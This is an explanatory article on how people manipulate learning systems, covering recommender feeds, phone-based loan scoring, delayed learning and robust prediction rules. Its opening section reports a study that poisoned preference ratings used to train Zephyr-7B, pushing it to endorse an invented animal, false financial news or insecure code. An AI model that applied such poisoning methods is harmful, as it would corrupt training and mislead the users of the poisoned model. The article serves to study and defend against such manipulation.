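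Researchers simulated a manipulative user's ratings, mixed them with ordinary ratings from a public dataset, and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the mixture. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were manipulative. They wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, or favour code with a security flaw.

| What the ratings promoted | Model's choice of it in two-option questions | Model's use of it in open-ended answers |
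|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The open-ended column matters most, because people who use a chatbot rarely give it two answers to choose from. In that column, manipulation failed to plant the false facts even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them manipulative. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them manipulative, the model gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think it is harder to override facts a model has already learned than to increase something it already does occasionally. That would explain why manipulation succeeded with the insecure code.

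They also found that the number of manipulative ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This fits the bound on collectives surprisingly well, although the bound concerns classifiers. Ordinary users don't rate answers about a made-up animal, so almost no ratings counter the manipulator's, and one person who repeats her ratings hundreds of times has the effect of a collective.

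The results are far from showing that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot. Zephyr has seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 10,000 ratings is very few for a popular service. If a company trained on a random 1% of its ratings, a user would have to submit 20,000 to get 200 into the training data. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of examples and couldn't test safeguards that companies may have. With a second training method, the effect was about 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This looks much weaker than the effect with the first method, though they call the two comparable.

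### A fair lever, or somebody else's problem?

Hardt and colleagues describe collective action as "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, people on platforms have legitimate interests that differ from the company's and are entitled to pursue them by coordinating the data they supply. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner make a similar case for musicians. In their simulation without any collective, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations, and a new singer has few other ways to reach listeners. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which also describes the playlist study, contrasts fans who change their own playlists with attacks that are "often artificially designed and sometimes malicious in intent".

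This is persuasive for the playlists but less so for the résumés. The fans like the song, the playlists are theirs, and a stranger who dislikes the result can skip it. For the résumés, *S*(*α*) counts everyone who would get the tag by using the mark, whether or not they know anything about databases. Some members may only be correcting a classifier that unfairly overlooked them, but a client who hires a member without the skill pays for something he won't get. He never agreed to take part, and unlike the listener, he may not find out for weeks.

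Powerful people can use these methods too. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that their method could let someone who controls many playlists pursue private gain, and could let popular artists become even more popular. By their figures, popular artists would benefit more than unknown ones. An unknown singer with 60 loyal fans might reach one playlist in 650, while a star who could persuade 20,000 people to add a new single would reach about one in five.

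## What can the operator do about it?

An operator can try to detect manipulation, make it not worth the effort, build a model that works despite it, or give people less reason to do it. All of these have drawbacks, which often affect users who weren't manipulating anything.

### Catching it

Filters for fabricated records can catch fake users, but they miss real people who act strategically, since nothing in those people's records is false.

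Lenders in East Africa have to deal with both scammers and ordinary customers who try to qualify for larger loans. Many of these lenders decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's approval rules, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. A lender can look for one person with 30 SIM cards. But in a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people gave the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. A lender can do much less about these customers, because their savings are real and its records are correct.

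An operator could instead try to detect the motive behind each skip. In an invented example, 2% of skips are strategic, and the detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of sincere skips. Out of 10,000 skips, it flags 160 strategic ones and 980 sincere ones. If the operator discards them all, 86% of the discarded skips are sincere, and the people who made them will keep hearing songs they dislike. The example is also optimistic, because the operator would need skips whose motives it already knew to train the detector.

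The operator could instead keep the records and try to correct them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry consider this extremely difficult, because people manipulate for many reasons and in many ways. The operator could also switch to a different signal. If Facebook noticed that users were choosing their "likes" strategically, it might start measuring how long they stayed on each post. Users could then find out and change how they scroll, and the three researchers warn that this back-and-forth erodes trust. The switch might still help the operator, because lingering on a dull post takes much more time than pressing "like". In the music-player experiment, people who were told that listening time mattered pressed "like" less, but they didn't clearly change how long they listened.

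Groups are easier to catch than individuals. Drivers who all go offline in the same minute, night after night, leave an obvious pattern. But a thousand fans who add the same song to their playlists in one week look much like a thousand people who have just discovered it, and a careful group can make itself harder to spot by spreading its actions over a month.

### Learning late

If an operator waits before using what it learns, a participant who gives something up now has to wait for her reward. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this idea into a general method. They imagine a third party that holds back each response for *D* rounds before the operator sees it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most a participant can gain by misleading the operator is

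*γ<sup>D</sup>*/(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is her discount factor. This is what she would gain if her action turned every later round from worthless to perfect, starting when the operator finally saw it. She will never give up more than this now. As *D* grows, the limit shrinks towards zero, and she behaves almost like a myopic participant.

In the earlier song example, skipping a song lowers the listener's utility by 1 and improves each later recommendation by 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.95, the improvements are worth 1.71 to her now, so she should skip. If the service ignores the skip for the next 11 recommendations, the improvements are worth only 1.71 × 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 0.97, so she should play the song. A delay of 10 would be slightly too short to change her choice.

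The service doesn't know the 0.09, so it would have to rely on the general formula, which is much more conservative. With the same discount factor, the formula requires a delay of 104 rounds to guarantee that nobody will give up more than 0.1 to mislead the operator. The required delay depends heavily on how patient the listener is.

| Discount factor per song | Value of the improvements without a delay | Shortest delay that stops her skipping |
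|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.71 | 11 songs |
| 0.99 | 8.91 | 218 songs |
| 0.999 | 89.9 | 4,497 songs |
| 1 | Unlimited | No delay is long enough |

The first row makes delay look better than it is, because few listeners are as impatient as a discount factor of 0.95 per song implies.

The delay also harms honest listeners. Someone who skips a song because she can't stand it has to wait 11 recommendations for the service to respond. If each of those recommendations would have been 0.09 better without the delay, she loses about 1 in total, as much as the other listener would have lost by skipping her own favourite song.

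The operator learns more slowly with this method. The simplest version runs *D* copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that the response to each copy's last action arrives before its next turn. Each copy sees only a fraction of the responses, and the operator's regret can be up to *D* times as large. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by planning a batch of actions in advance and learning from all the responses together. For pricing, their bound on regret then grows roughly in proportion to √*T* + 1/(1 − *γ*), where *T* is the number of sales and *γ* is the discount factor. With 10,000 sales and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 100 + 20 = 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would give 2,000.

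Even with a delay, participants may still mislead the operator when they lose almost nothing by it. This does little harm in pricing, where a buyer who values a good at 8 might refuse a price of 7.95 and leave the seller's estimate slightly low. It can matter more in a security game, because an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets might choose the one that misleads the defender most. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore use learning algorithms that tolerate wrong answers in these borderline cases. If the operator doesn't know how patient participants are, it can in some settings run several versions of the algorithm with progressively longer delays, though this adds further regret.

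Cen, Ilyas and Mądry object that delays are unlikely to deter users who care only about the long run, and the last row of the table supports them. A possible reply is that even a perfectly patient listener may leave the service, and Haghtalab and colleagues note that a discount factor can represent this uncertainty. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving after each song, she should behave as if her discount factor were 0.999. But the service would then have to wait 4,497 songs to deter her from manipulating it. About 99% of listeners would have left by then, so almost none would benefit from what it learned.

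The objection is therefore largely right about music. Delay is more promising where participants are impatient, as Amin and colleagues argued advertisers are. Delay also conflicts with the responsiveness that services try to offer. Spotify updates active listeners' profiles several times a day, and a service that waited weeks would seem slow. A determined listener can also wait out the delay, or make the same sacrifice often enough that some of it is always about to take effect.

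### Building a model that expects it

An operator can also accept that people will change their behaviour, and choose a model that works reasonably well when they do. To build such a model, the operator needs to know how easily people can change each thing it records. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Nairobi with a phone app and 1,557 participants.

The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, much as a digital lender's app would. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them. In some weeks they paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They compared these weeks with weeks when behaviour earned nothing to estimate a number *c* for each behaviour, where changing the behaviour by *n* units costs the participant ½*cn*². If she earns *β*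 for each unit, her best choice is to change the behaviour by *β*/*c* units.

*c* was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A standard rule for guessing income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent and added 0.625 cents for each call. According to the model, an average participant who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call. Björkegren and colleagues list how hard it is to change each of more than 60 behaviours in a 2026 online appendix to the paper. People could very easily change the number of texts they sent, but found it extremely hard to change the average length of their calls.

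If everybody sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the operator could correct for it by adding 11 back. But some people are better at gaming the rule than others. Participants at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th percentile. The operator can't tell which participants are which, so a low number of texts might mean that somebody has a high income or that she is good at gaming the rule.

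The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule relies less on behaviours that are easy to change. For income, it cut the deduction for each text from 0.395 cents to 0.107, but reduced the payment for each call only from 0.625 cents to 0.542. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. They told some participants only the goal, and showed others the formula and a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical difference (the root mean squared error) between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

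| | Participants knew only the goal | Participants saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. If the operator switched to the robust rule when publishing, the error rose by only 9.3%, so the switch removed about 59% of the increase.

Once people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.495). People who saw the standard formula for income sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls, but these estimates are too imprecise to be very informative.

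The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict manipulation. The model's prediction was that the standard rule's error would reach $7.78 when people saw the formula, but the actual error was $4.64. Neither rule predicted individual incomes well, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. An early version of the paper was called *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), but "robust" is more accurate than "proof" because the improved rule also did worse once people knew how it worked.

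A more common response to gaming is to retrain the model regularly on new data, but a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how this can fail. The standard method first relies on an easily changed behaviour. People change it, so the retrained model relies on other behaviours instead. People then have reason to change those, and the next model returns to the first behaviour. The model was still switching back and forth after 1,000 rounds. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

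The robust approach also has drawbacks for honest people. A high earner who naturally sends few texts gets less credit for it than she would under the standard rule. When nobody was manipulating their behaviour, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the standard rule's. The operator also has to pay for the experiments. A cheaper alternative is to ask people how much they think others would change their behaviour. The researchers asked 171 people, and their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these answers predicted income much better than the standard rule did, but they predicted intelligence no better. Under any of these rules, a determined participant can still improve her score, and the people who are best at manipulation gain the most.

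The participants in Nairobi were exploiting a fixed rule, like the borrower who paid down her credit card before applying for a loan. They weren't trying to change what a model would learn, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about behavioural manipulation. A music service could use the same idea by giving more weight to signals that are hard to fake. But how hard it is for a listener to skip a song depends on how much she likes it, which is what the service is trying to find out.

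### Making honesty safer

When people manipulate a service to get better recommendations, the operator can try to make this unnecessary. Haupt and colleagues suggest three ways to do so in their model, where minority users avoid mainstream items they like so that the platform won't mistake them for majority users.

One option is to build the model as if the minority were larger than it is, for example by duplicating some of its records in the training data. The platform then recognises minority users more readily, so they have less need to stand out, but it also mistakes more majority users for minority users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users belong to a minority and the platform has the noisy measurement of taste described earlier. It recognises 46 of the minority users and mistakes about 16 majority users for them. If it acts as though the minority were twice as large, it recognises 62 minority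 users but mistakes about 41 majority users for them, so 16 people gain and about 25 lose.

Another option is what Haupt and colleagues call an automatic incognito mode. The platform promises that its recommendations to a user will never depend on whether that user consumes mainstream items. In the earlier example, minority users then no longer have a reason to avoid mainstream items, so the platform reaches the equilibrium where everybody is honest, which is better for both groups.

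Haupt and colleagues expect minority users to enjoy the cold start more under this policy but to get worse recommendations afterwards. In the example they lose nothing, because they like mainstream items as much as minority-preferred ones. If they liked only half of mainstream items, their later recommendations would be worse. Users also have to believe the promise, which they have no easy way to check. A user determined to shape her profile can still exaggerate her taste for the content that counts towards it.

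The platform can also make newcomers easier to identify by changing what it shows during the cold start. In the example, newcomers see all three types of content equally often, and an honest minority user has a 26% chance of consuming something minority-preferred. If the platform stopped showing mainstream items, that chance would rise to 36%. But her enjoyment of the cold start would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, because half of what she saw would be majority-preferred content, which she never likes. The platform would also no longer learn that almost everybody likes mainstream items. Newcomers who cared enough about later recommendations could still behave strategically.

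### A cheaper way to object

In Shirali's model, a listener who wants calm music has to refuse an absorbing singer to change what the service plays. If the singer is worth 8 to her and calm music 10, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 5 recommendations ahead. Shirali also considers a service with a small button that takes some effort to press and has no direct benefit for the user. Pressing it lets her express disinterest without giving up the song, so she doesn't have to look as far ahead, and the difference is considerable.

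The earlier break-even condition gives a rough idea of how much. If changing the recommendations costs her *e* once, she needs a horizon of more than

1 + *e*/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)),

where *r*(*b*) is the value of calm music and *r*(*a*) the value of the singer. Refusing the singer costs 8, which gives the horizon of 5. If pressing the button costs only 0.5, she needs a horizon of just 1.25. When the singer is worth 9.5, the horizon falls from 20 to 2.

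This calculation assumes that pressing the button, which takes the user a little effort, works as well as refusing the song. A service that earns money from listening time may not want it to. The singer keeps her listening six minutes longer than calm music does, and the service would lose that time if it responded to the button. It therefore has little reason to respond unless it thinks she will otherwise start refusing songs or leave.

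The button makes the service easier to influence, but it also makes the data more accurate. The listener no longer has to refuse a song she would enjoy, so the operator can tell what she enjoys from her listening and what she wants next from the button.

### Algorithms that give no reason to manipulate

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry define the goal more generally. They call an algorithm *κ*-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to manipulate it and guarantees them an average payoff of at least *κ*. The guarantee matters because a service that played songs at random would also give users no incentive to manipulate it.

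To approach this goal, they suggest that an operator offer several algorithms to choose from or give people a direct way to say what they want. If the horror fan in their earlier example could choose a feed with only horror films, she would enjoy 80% of her recommendations without having to ignore anything, compared with 79% through manipulation. The jazz fan who skipped a track she liked could instead play it and ask for more variety.

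The operator gets cleaner data from both of them, and their choices may also show what they distrusted about the old algorithm. The horror fan's clicks now reflect her real tastes, but the operator still can't learn from them whether she likes comedies, because she never sees any.

An operator loses much more by making its algorithm trustworthy when its interests conflict with the user's. A shop can remove a buyer's reason to hold out for a lower price by charging her a fixed price whatever she does, but then it can't profit from what it learns about her. The shop loses nothing by doing this if the buyer is as patient as it is.

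Users must also know that an algorithm is trustworthy. People in the music-player experiment seem to have relied partly on what they already believed about music services, and people who had trained an AI to be fair kept refusing unfair offers after the training ended. So an operator that removed every reason for manipulation might still receive manipulated data for some time.

### Controls on real feeds

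Some large services already give people direct ways to influence what they see. On Xiaohongshu, users can choose the channels that interest them, or press and hold a post to mark it "Not interested". Douyin has similar feedback options, according to Li and colleagues. Spotify lets listeners exclude music from their taste profiles, and has tested a feature that lets them type corrections.

Explicit feedback, such as a "like", can mislead the operator about what people enjoy. One TikTok user surveyed by Haupt and colleagues sometimes "likes" animal videos and comedy to get away from darker content, and reported liking things just to see more of that type, even without enjoying them. Haupt and colleagues argue that operators can take explicit feedback at face value because people don't have to give up anything they enjoy to provide it, but that also makes it easier for people to influence their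 feeds this way.

Explicit feedback buttons don't always spare users the trouble of signalling through their ordinary actions. The people Li and colleagues interviewed mostly used explicit feedback to remove inappropriate content and make recommendations more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they often used ordinary actions deliberately. One design student, for example, quickly skips Douyin videos she would normally enjoy, in the hope of seeing something different. Pressing "Not interested" would be misleading, since she is interested and has only seen too many similar videos. A button for "I like this, but show me something else" would suit her better.

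Since most people rarely use explicit controls, an operator that relied on them alone would learn mostly about its more expressive users.

There is little evidence on whether the controls work. Some interviewees had to press "Not interested" repeatedly, and a written request backfired in the Spotify test. These findings suggest that people might go back to skipping things they like when the controls seem to have no effect, but neither finding comes from an independent test of a live service.

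These controls help people improve their own recommendations, but they don't discourage anyone from trying to change other people's. The guitarist who skips a rival's songs could also use the controls to make the system recommend those songs less to others.
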